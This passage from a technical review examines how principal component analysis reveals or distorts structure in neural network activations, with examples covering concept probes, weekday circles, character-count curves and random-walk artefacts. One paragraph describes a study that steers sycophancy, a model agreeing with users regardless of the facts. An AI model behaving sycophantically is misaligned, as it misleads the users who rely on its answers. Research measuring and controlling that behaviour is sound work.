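Information about coherence was nevertheless present. Lee trained linear probes to distinguish coherent prompts from all the others and tested them on cases that were not in the training data in any wording. Lee measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. A probe that called every prompt incoherent would be right 80% of the time here but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The trained probes' balanced accuracy was 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18, where the two-axis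 view held less of the variance. Classifiers that used only the number of tokens or the wording reached at most 0.54.

Lee also shuffled the labels within each case 1,999 times, and the probe never did as well as with the true labels. The result remained significant after a correction for choosing the best of 35 depths, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the controls were the only coherent prompts, so something about the way Lee wrote them could have helped the probe, although the wording classifiers did not detect any such difference.

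Balanced accuracy was exactly 0.50 at the embedding, as expected, because the last token's embedding contains no information about the words before it. The rise over later layers shows that information reached that token, but the model could have computed part of it earlier, at the tokens of the statement itself.

A second set of probes predicted the model's own verdict on whether a prompt was coherent, and reached a score of 0.92 at layer 17. The verdict was "coherent" for only 12 of the 85 prompts, so each of the five test sets contained two or three such prompts on average, and one of them could change its set's score by about 0.2. The five scores ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. At best, this result shows that the activations predict the verdict before the model writes it. Lee did not intervene on the activations, so the results don't establish that the model uses the direction found by either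 probe.

Measured against the expected labels, the model's own verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the probe. The activations may therefore contain a distinction that the model's answers only partly reflect, much as the recurrent networks retained information that their task did not require.

### How PCA compares with methods that use labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. Each method was given 144 training passages per concept, half of which expressed the concept. *AxBench* then tested how well each method detected the concept in new passages and how well it steered the model. Steering means adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's activations so that the model brings the concept into its replies.

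The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is low if any of them is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
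| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA was far behind at detection because of how Wu and colleagues applied it. They computed the first component from the passages that express the concept, after subtracting the mean of those passages. This subtraction removes whatever the passages have in common, so the component shows how passages about the bridge differ from each other, not how they differ from other passages.

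Including passages without the concept would bring the difference back. With two groups of equal size, the covariance matrix of all the points is

C = Σ + ¼δδᵀ,

so the concept adds |δ|²/4 to the variance along the difference of means. PCA ranks that direction first only if the addition outweighs every other source of variation. Wu and colleagues tried PCA on all the passages and found no significant difference in the results, which suggests that for most concepts it did not.

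The detection scores of the labelled methods also need some caution. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts were recognisable from vocabulary alone. Differences in style may also have made the concepts easier to detect, because GPT-4o mini wrote the passages with the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it.

PCA scored slightly higher than the linear probe in steering, reversing their order at detection, but their scores of 0.105 and 0.098 are too close to favour either. The probe nearly matched the difference of means at detection but had less than half its effect in steering. Logistic regression showed a similar pattern in the experiments with Spanish translations. Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than any of these methods. Later work disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders, and *Steering LLMs?*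 (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines, but this dispute does not concern PCA.

Using a single component is a severe restriction. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside language models, Mueller and colleagues (2025) let PCA use as many components as needed. They run a model on two inputs, copy the candidate components from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For instance, adding the units digits carries a one in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If the components represent the carry, copying them from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run should change the answer from 42 to 32.

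PCA supplies the axes in this test, but a procedure that uses labels selects the relevant components. The procedure selects them using training data, and the score comes from other data. Elman did not separate selection from testing in this way when he picked components 1 and 11.

How PCA compares with newer methods depends on the task. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations with different directions in different regions of the space, and compares its method with the benchmark's published scores. On questions about the attributes of entities, the method beat PCA and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, it beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points, but the paper reports an advantage over PCA only for the Gemma model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on an open competition using the same benchmark,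 found that nonlinear methods improved results substantially, a gain that a search for better straight axes would miss.

Liu and Han compared PCA with independent component analysis, which also uses no labels. When a classifier could use only a few components, independent components consistently worked better than principal components. They conclude that departure from a Gaussian shape is a better sign of an interpretable direction than variance.

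PCA did best in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user regardless of the facts. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs of prompts, each with one sycophantic and one honest prompt, and subtracted the activation vectors within each pair. They ran PCA on these differences and kept the first 100 or 150 components, depending on the model. To steer the model, they multiplied the part of each activation vector inside this subspace by β² and the rest by β, so a β above 1 strengthens the part inside the subspace relative to the rest.

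A reliable control should change behaviour steadily as its setting increases. Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between β and the behaviour averaged 0.92. When the control was instead adding a multiple of the difference of means, the correlation averaged −0.12, so increasing the multiple often had the opposite of the intended effect.

The two methods differ in more than their choice of axes, because the PCA method rescales at least 100 directions while the other adds a single vector, the difference of means. Chen and colleagues subtract this average difference before computing the components, so the components describe how individual pairs depart from it. Keeping 100 components can preserve a behaviour that varies in many ways, but anyone plotting only the first two would still need separate evidence that those two axes matter.

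## Weekdays, months and character counts as curves in language models

A single axis, such as a truth direction, is enough for a property with two values. Weekdays have seven values in a repeating order, and a straight line cannot put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in sequence. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for properties that need at least two axes and found weekdays and months arranged in circles. Researchers have since traced such circles to the statistics of text and tested whether models use them for calendar arithmetic.

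### Isolating weekdays before PCA

PCA of all activations would probably miss the weekdays because they make up so few tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a weekday, the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 10 around the overall mean, and the activations otherwise have a variance of 1 in every direction. The circle adds only 0.001 × 10²/2 = 0.05 to the variance along each axis of its plane. In a real layer, many unrelated directions would have more variance than the circle's axes. Among weekday tokens alone, the circle adds 50 along each axis, which makes it easy to find with PCA.

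An analyst who doesn't know what to look for cannot select the right tokens in advance. Engels and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that Solinsky and Pakhomov later used to study grammatical number. A sparse autoencoder computes the strengths of the features in an activation vector x as f = ReLU(Ex), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs x as Df. Each column of D, called a dictionary element, is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E and D to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most strengths at zero. The dictionary for Mistral 7B, an open model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, had 65,536 elements.

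A sparse autoencoder usually uses several elements to represent a circle. When Engels and colleagues trained one with ten elements on points from a single circle, the elements spread out around it, and only some of them were active for any one point. Neighbouring elements point in similar directions, so clustering by cosine similarity can group them. For each cluster, the researchers reconstructed the activation vectors from its elements alone, dropped the vectors for which none of these elements were active, and ran PCA on the rest.

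In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, principal component analysis showed circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared along components 2 and 3, because component 1 measured how strongly the cluster was active. Each circle's radius varied with this strength, so the full shape was closer to a cone. In Mistral 7B, "winter" fell between December and January.

Luck is a poor explanation for months appearing in calendar order around a circle. Engels and colleagues did have many chances to find an orderly picture, since they inspected about 500 of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 of 2,700 in Mistral. But twelve points on a circle can appear in about 20 million different orders, even if rotations and reflections count as the same order.

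### Why seven days form a circle

A circle appears whenever the similarity between days depends in a suitable way on their distance around the week. To see why, put the centred activation vectors in the rows of a matrix X. The equation for a principal component, Cu = λu, then becomes XᵀXu = Nλu. Multiplying both sides by X gives

XXᵀ(Xu) = Nλ(Xu).

Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two points, and Xu lists the points' positions along u. The PCA positions along each component therefore form an eigenvector of this similarity matrix.

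Take one vector for each day and number the days from j = 0 for Monday to j = 6 for Sunday. Assume that the similarity is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Monday's row of the matrix is then

1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6.

Each row after the first is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

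Now try a wave that completes k cycles in a week, with positions cos(2πkj/7). Multiplying by the matrix combines each day with the two days at every distance d, and

cos(2πk(j + d)/7) + cos(2πk(j − d)/7) = 2 cos(2πkd/7) cos(2πkj/7).

The result is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on the day, so the wave is an eigenvector. If c_d is the similarity at distance d, its eigenvalue is

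λₖ = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(2πk/7) + 2c₂ cos(4πk/7) + 2c₃ cos(6πk/7).

The sine and cosine waves with the same k have the same eigenvalue. Subtracting the mean removes the constant wave, k = 0, and leaves three pairs.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue of each wave | Share of variance, both waves | Order around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 71.7% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.32 | 15.9% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
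| 3 | 0.25 | 12.4% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The first pair of principal components places day j at 0.64 × (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), which gives seven evenly spaced points in calendar order. The other pairs also place the days on circles, but in a different order. Calendar order comes first because the similarity between days falls with their distance in the week. If all different days were equally similar, the six eigenvalues would be equal and no plane would capture more variance than another.

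The first plane captures 71.7% of the variance but still distorts the similarities. The cosine between neighbouring days is 0.30 in the full centred space and 0.62 in the plane. More importantly, the derivation does not involve adding days. A clear circle shows that the model represents weekdays with cyclic similarities, which could also be true of a model that cannot do calendar arithmetic.

### Circles from word counts

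Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the cyclic similarities come from. They studied word embedding models, which give each word a fixed vector based on which words occur near each other. These vectors approximate the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entry for words i and j is roughly

log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)),

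where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. If the value for two months depends only on the time between them, the part of the matrix for months is circulant, and the months form a circle.

Real text approximately meets this condition, and both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model had the predicted shape. The embeddings are stronger evidence because a table of word vectors performs no arithmetic that could explain the circle.

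The circle of months survived in embeddings of moderate dimension even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, which still connect the months indirectly.

Their theory also covers sequences with two ends, such as historical years. The components are again waves of increasing frequency, but they form an open curve with ripples instead of a closed loop. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to other symmetries and use it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

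### Changing the day in an arithmetic problem

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts ending in phrases such as "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day with one to seven days added, and every starting month with one to twelve months added.

| | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
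|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, even though it has both circles. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues edited the activation vector at the starting day or month. They kept its first five principal components and fitted a linear map, or "circular probe", from these to positions on a circle. They then moved the vector from one day's position to another's, for example from Monday's to Thursday's, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts.

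In early layers, the circular intervention shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components. It had an advantage in that comparison, however, because it erased any remaining information about the original day, whereas the five-component method left the rest of the vector unchanged.

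The probe can also overstate how well the days form a circle. It uses five components to fit seven days, which is enough to fit almost any order fairly well. If every prompt about the same day gave the same vector, and we shuffled the days' positions on the circle, the expected fit would still be 5/6, by the formula d/(n − 1) from Bullinaria's test. The intervention shows that the chosen plane carries the identity of the day, but does not by itself show that the calendar order matters.

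A further test is more convincing because it used the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in Mistral's layer 8. A plane has only two dimensions, so the expected fit for shuffled days is 2/6. Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative value means that the model favoured the new answer. The average was −2.01 in the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the probe fitted to five components. When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the probe's plane gave 0.03.

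### Adding months in base ten

These interventions changed the day or month that the model started from, but did not show how the model adds to it. Engels and colleagues found no clear circle in the leading principal components at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. They then used regression to subtract the parts of the activation vectors that depended separately on the starting day and on the number of days added. In Mistral's layer 25, the remainder formed a clear circle of answers.

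The subtraction leaves such a circle intact, because cos(2π(a + b)/7) averages to zero over the seven values of either a or b. It removes only the variation that had kept the circle from showing up in PCA. Engels and colleagues suggested that the model might compute the answer by combining angles, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different procedure in Llama 3.1 8B. For "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circle of months is present at the word "August". At the final token, the sum appears in layer 18, and a circle of answers appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

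To locate the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained a search for directions that had the right effect when copied from one prompt to another. Copying the activations along these directions from "6+8=" into prompts about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying them from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem made it answer 14 or, oddly, 114. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

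The reverse experiment rules out simple rotation around a circle of twelve months at this stage. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on such a circle, but copying them into addition problems produced different numbers.

Layer 18 contains circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 10, for example, 4 and 14 coincide. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 units that write to such circles. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other units in that part of the layer lowered it only to 86%.

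This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the month on the first circle changes the number the model adds. But it is evidence against the idea that the addition happens on the visible circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may still combine angles directly. They also did not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

### The space between two days

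A viewer may also want to interpret the gaps between points on a circle. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation vector towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the model represents time continuously around the circle.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The first principal component mainly followed the hour, while the second and third contained the circle of weekdays. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved days by similar amounts.

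Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far outside the weekday plane, along the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction 1.1 hours later one way and 1.8 hours earlier the other. The model therefore uses a representation of time that a plot of the weekday circle doesn't show.

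Natural text can make the gaps between weekdays on the circle look occupied. In excerpts from web pages, activation vectors for the same weekday were scattered across the plane by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from differences in context that shifted all seven days together.

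Small changes to the activations in layer 2 also affected later layers least near the seven weekdays, and more between them. This suggests seven separate states, although the scores of the weekday names account for part of the pattern. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous property such as colour.

### Counting the characters in a line

Researchers have studied how a language model builds a curve that represents character counts and how that curve affects its output. Some texts start a new line when the next word would make the current line exceed a fixed width. To predict these line breaks, a model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives tokens and not individual characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

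They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activation vectors of all tokens with the same character count. Averaging removes much of the variation between words, so it isolates the count before PCA, much as selecting a cluster isolated the weekdays. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance of the 150 averages.

The first three components show a curve resembling a helix, and the next three show a more complicated twist. A three-axis view therefore omits half of the subspace, and two counts that look close may be far apart along the other components. The view also omits the scatter of individual tokens, because the 95% refers only to the averages. Probes trained to read the count had a root mean squared error of about five characters.

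A different probe, a linear regression, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A curve allows the same prediction if it advances steadily in one direction while bending in others, so this result does not show that the counts lie along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the bends help the model keep 150 counts distinguishable without making some of the vectors extremely long.

The bends follow from the same mathematics as the weekday circle. Suppose that many points are arranged in a loop and each is similar only to its close neighbours. Keeping five eigenvectors retains the constant wave and the first two pairs. If their eigenvalues are nearly equal, the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ becomes proportional to

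1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ.

The similarity is 5 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72, −1.25 at about 104 and 1 at 180, so it falls below zero and then rises again, although distant points were originally unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in the model's character counts. So ripples can come from fitting many values into few dimensions and need not have a meaning of their own.

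Interventions provided evidence that the model uses the curve. Removing the leading components greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. As a control, the researchers removed a random subspace of the same size. They also took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the average for other counts. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

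They could also explain how the model compares the count with the line's width. An attention head is a part of a transformer that uses dot products to determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. Certain heads transform the two curves so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then large when the line is almost full, so the head attends to the previous line break. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate of the remaining space than any one could.

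Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues took such a boundary from a three-axis PCA view of averages and applied it to real tokens. It ranked a token followed by a line break above one that wasn't with probability 0.91.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks a character-count curve as a small transformer trains on text with a fixed line width. The curve emerges at about the same time as accurate line-break prediction. Removing the curve's subspace has no effect early in training, but has a growing effect as the curve forms.

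## Principal-component pictures of data with a known origin

A shape in a PCA plot, like the ripples in the character-count curve, may not have a separate cause in the network. One way to find out which shapes are suspect is to run PCA on data whose origin is known. If a random process produces the same picture as a network, the picture is not evidence that the network did anything more orderly. This test can also reveal what a plot leaves out, as when researchers train a network to compute two features but only one appears in the plot.

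### Random walks that look purposeful

A random walk is a sequence of points, each equal to the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk in many dimensions. They wanted to understand a common way of visualising training, which treats all of a network's weights after each update as one point and plots its path along the first two principal components. Earlier researchers had noticed that those two components hold most of the variance.

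Suppose that the walk has n steps and far more than n dimensions. Random steps are then almost perpendicular to each other, and we can scale them to have length 1. As with the weekdays, the positions along each principal component form an eigenvector of the matrix of dot products between points. The inverse of this matrix is simpler to work with. Apart from one corner, it has 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side of it and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by a series of positions pₜ gives 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₊₁, and for a cosine wave

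2 cos(πkt/n) − cos(πk(t − 1)/n) − cos(πk(t + 1)/n) = 2[1 − cos(πk/n)] cos(πkt/n).

The result is the same wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. Subtracting the mean position takes care of the two ends of the walk and leaves the cosines with a whole number k of half-cycles. The PCA eigenvalue is the inverse of the number in front, which is about n²/(π²k²) for small k. The variances are therefore proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These fractions add up to π²/6, so component k has a share of

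6/(π²k²),

or 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8% for the first three.

A two-axis view of a random walk thus captures 76% of the variance, even though the walk spreads over thousands of dimensions. With θ = πt/n, the first component follows cos θ and the second follows ½ cos 2θ, which equals cos²θ − ½, so the walk appears as an orderly arc of a parabola. It moves from one end of the first axis to the other and reverses direction on the second axis exactly halfway through. The arc is a Lissajous curve, and other pairs of components give more elaborate ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula closely.

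Real training also pulls the weights towards values that lower the error. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled this by moving the point a fraction α of the way back to the origin at each step. For about 1/(2α) steps, the path still looks like a free random walk. After that, the point moves randomly around a sphere and the variance spreads more evenly over the components. In walks of 1,000 steps, α = 0.0001 made almost no visible difference, while α = 0.1 made the curves unrecognisable.

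They then compared these results with ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps and recorded the weights at every step during the first, middle and last 1,500. To make PCA feasible, they first projected the weights at random into 30,000 dimensions. Each component's share of the variance matched that of a random walk, except for the first component's, which was larger, especially at the end of training. The paths also looked almost the same as a random walk's, but with a small outward turn at the ends of the parabola. A random walk with a steady drift has these properties, because the first component follows the drift and the others behave as if there were none.

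The network classified 71% of validation images correctly, so its weights had certainly not moved purely at random. A resemblance to a random walk therefore does not show that a network learned nothing. A smooth arc and a high share of variance also do not show that training followed a simple path with early, middle and late phases. However, the first component held more variance than it would for a random walk, which suggests that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction.

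The same problem can affect hidden activations. Each layer of a language model adds to the residual stream, so the path of one token through the layers resembles a walk. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, mentions descriptions of such paths as two processes, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. Random updates would produce both patterns. In the post's simulations, 250 points in only 25 dimensions already looked suspiciously regular. Elman's trajectories are less prone to this error because he took his axes from thousands of separate sentences and compared paths only a few words long.

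A reader commenting on the post warned against dismissing every such curve. The reader argued that if a process develops in stages, the turning point on the second component may mark the middle of that development, which can differ from the middle of the recording. The reader had only partly proved this, but it is a reason to check where the turn occurs.

A suitable control shuffles the steps between points and adds them up again to make a new path. This removes the order of the steps but keeps the start and end points, and so any overall drift. Shuffling the points themselves would not work, because PCA ignores their order and would return the same components, with only the line joining the points scrambled. Reversing randomly chosen steps removes the drift too, while leaving the step lengths unchanged. If the real path turns at a different place from paths with shuffled steps, or has a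 larger first component than paths with reversed steps, the difference needs another explanation.

### Waves without an oscillation

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, studied recordings of brain activity and other data that change smoothly over time or space. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording's (2023) commentary on the paper, explains that PCA can produce wave-like components from such data even if nothing in them oscillates. Both smoothness and small shifts between recordings can cause this.

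A made-up example with four moments in time shows the effect of smoothness. Each recording is now one point, and its four coordinates are the values at the four moments. Suppose that all four have the same variance, and that their correlation is 0.8 for moments one step apart, 0.5 for two and 0.2 for three. The covariance matrix then has these components:

| Component | Share of variance | Signs at the four moments |
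|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9% | + + + + |
| 2 | 23.1% | + + − − |
| 3 | 4.1% | + − − + |
| 4 | 1.9% | + − + − |

Each component changes sign once more than the one before. With more moments, these patterns would look like waves of increasing frequency, even though the only assumption was that values close together in time are similar. A slow drift, a blurred measurement or any other process with the same correlations gives the same components.

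Dyer and Kording illustrate this ambiguity with three sets of points that share the same principal components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussian clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. They add that a more specialised method is not necessarily safer, because one variant of PCA, built to find rotations in brain activity, can show rotations where there are none.

Shifts in time work differently. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ. One component is enough to describe them. But researchers often combine neurons from separate recording sessions, in which the response starts a little earlier or later. If neuron i has a small shift τᵢ, its activity is

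aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the rate of change of z. The second term has a different time course and a different pattern across neurons, so PCA produces a second component. This component rises and then falls below zero, since the bell curve first goes up and then comes down. Larger shifts add further components with more turns. In the paper's data from a memory task, the second and third components looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the paper considers them probable artefacts.

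If the response is a bell curve and the shifts average zero and are unrelated to the strengths, the second component has about s²/(2σ²) times the variance of the first, where σ is the standard deviation of the curve and s is the standard deviation of the shifts. With σ = 300 milliseconds and s = 100 milliseconds, the ratio is 1/18, or 5.6%, which is large enough to notice in a plot.

An analyst can record all the units of an artificial network at once, which avoids the problem of separate sessions. But units may still respond to the same event at slightly different steps, and the second component would then reflect a real difference in timing, not a second signal.

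Large shifts can produce complete sine and cosine waves. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) generated one random signal of 250 numbers and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount, with numbers pushed off one end returning at the other. PCA of the copies gave sines and cosines because of the same kind of cyclic similarity that puts the weekdays in a circle.

Given these findings, we cannot infer an oscillation from wave-like components, or a rotation from a pair of them, but not every pattern is suspect. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, which gives each number of protons its own embedding. The first two principal components separate even numbers from odd ones and also show periodic structure. In phantom oscillations, each component usually has its own frequency, and lower frequencies hold more variance. The paper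 concludes that the pattern in its network is different.

The division into even and odd is the more convincing part. Smoothness makes neighbouring numbers similar, but this division separates every number from its neighbours. Smoothness alone would not put such an alternating pattern in the first two components. In the example with four moments, that pattern came last, with 1.9% of the variance. A slow wave along the number line would have been much weaker evidence.

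### Simulating the same smoothness

Detecting a phantom oscillation requires comparing the recordings with simulated data that have the same smoothness but no oscillation. Splitting the recordings in half and checking that both halves give the same components does not detect it, because both halves are equally smooth. *Monte Carlo SSA* describes an early version of this test for singular spectrum analysis, which applies PCA to overlapping stretches of a single time series. The test compares the components with those from simulated "coloured" noise, in which nearby values are correlated, and counts an oscillation as real only if it is stronger than such noise would produce.

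Shuffling the values in time is a weaker control because it destroys smoothness along with any oscillation, so a real recording will differ from its shuffled versions merely because it is smooth. In research on rhythms in human attention, Brookshire (2022) claimed that tests based on shuffling produced false positives at extreme rates, and proposed comparing the data with simulations in which each value depends on the previous one plus noise. *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually* replies that shuffling correctly tests for the absence of any structure in time, and that a separate step can then distinguish periodic from non-periodic structure. Both sides accept that differing from shuffled data does not by itself establish a rhythm.

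Analysts can also simulate data from signals they choose. *Correlated X-ray and optical variability in KV UMa*, a study of an astronomical X-ray source, applied PCA to measurements of how the source's X-rays and visible light vary together. The researchers suspected that many of the components were spurious, so they built 297 artificial measurements from two signals plus noise and adjusted the signals until the first six components resembled those of the real data. Only the first of these six orderly components looked much like either signal, so the components' shapes did not reveal the two signals that had produced them.

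### Features that a network computes with little variance

PCA can also hide something the network has learned. Estimating how often this is likely to happen requires a network with known features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, created such networks by training models to compute several features of their inputs. Their first experiments included a hard, nonlinear feature. A natural way to compute it is to add four binary values and work from the sum, which ranges from 0 to 4.

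Even after a network had learned all the features, its activations represented some much more strongly than others. The bias depended on a feature's complexity, when the network learned it, how common it was in the data, and its position in the output sequence. None of these properties measures how well the network computes the feature.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) conclude that learning order only partly explains the gap between simple and hard features. Features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the representation, and networks usually learn simple features first. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrows the gap but does not remove it.

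A further reason may be that a nonlinear feature needs intermediate steps, and these also take up variance. The hand-made XOR network, with boundaries at x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, gives a small example. Suppose that a third hidden unit simply copies another input, x₃, which is 0 or 1 independently of the first two. One output unit reports XOR and another reports x₃, and both are always correct. Over the eight possible inputs, the principal components of the three hidden units are:

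| Direction in hidden unit space | What it follows | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | The number of 1s among x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 | 40% |
| (0, 0, 1) | x₃ | 0.25 | 40% |
| (1, −1, 0) | XOR | 0.125 | 20% |

The first two components account for 80% of the variance, but the direction that the XOR output unit reads is perpendicular to both. A plot of these components shows the count from which the network computes XOR, not XOR itself. An analyst who knew to colour the points by XOR would see one group in the middle and the other on both sides of it. Without the colours, only one of the two outputs, x₃, would have its own axis.

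Lampinen and colleagues also note that the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not equivalent in this way. XOR is again an example. A different network could use one hidden unit that switches on only for (1, 0) and another only for (0, 1). In that network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a point in hidden unit space, whereas in the first network (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. No linear map turns either arrangement into the other, because a map cannot separate points that coincide. Comparing the two networks with linear maps would therefore make them look different, although they compute the same function.

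The bias also seems to occur outside small artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues cite Fel and others, who observed similar biases in larger models trained on more naturalistic data.

A network may therefore compute a feature that is missing from the leading components, and a feature with more variance is not necessarily more important. A feature that appears in the view is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Even an intervention may not settle which features the network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann note that when changing a linear feature is enough to change the output, a nonlinear feature may still have a role that the intervention overrides.

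An analyst can measure how much a particular view would miss by planting a feature in the data. For example, they can choose half of the activation vectors at random and add the same vector, with length g and a random direction, to each. This creates two groups and adds a variance of g²/4 along that direction. The groups will usually stay hidden in a two-axis view until this variance is comparable with that of the second component. In Bullinaria's network with 300 hidden units, that would take roughly 7.8% of the variance. If a linear probe tested on new points can detect the feature at a much smaller g, its absence from the plot is very weak evidence that it is absent from the data.

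This control tests the view without using the network. Training the network to compute an additional known feature, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann did, takes longer but also shows how much variance such a feature accounts for in the network's representations.

### Directions that predict brain activity

Although nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, researchers can test its principal components against an outside measurement, such as the brain activity of people listening to the same words. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A low-rank space captures linear alignment between LLM and human neural activity*, did this with three datasets. One contained recordings from 1,330 electrodes in the brains of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast. The other two contained recordings from people watching a film and brain scans of people listening to stories. The models included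 GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and a version of GPT-2 with random weights.

For each word, Paris and Finn took the model's activation vector and used linear regression to predict the brain's response. They then limited the regression to k directions and increased k until the predictions on held-out data were close to their best. They tried two sets of directions: the first k principal components of the activation vectors, and the k directions that best accounted for the predicted brain responses, which they found with reduced-rank regression.

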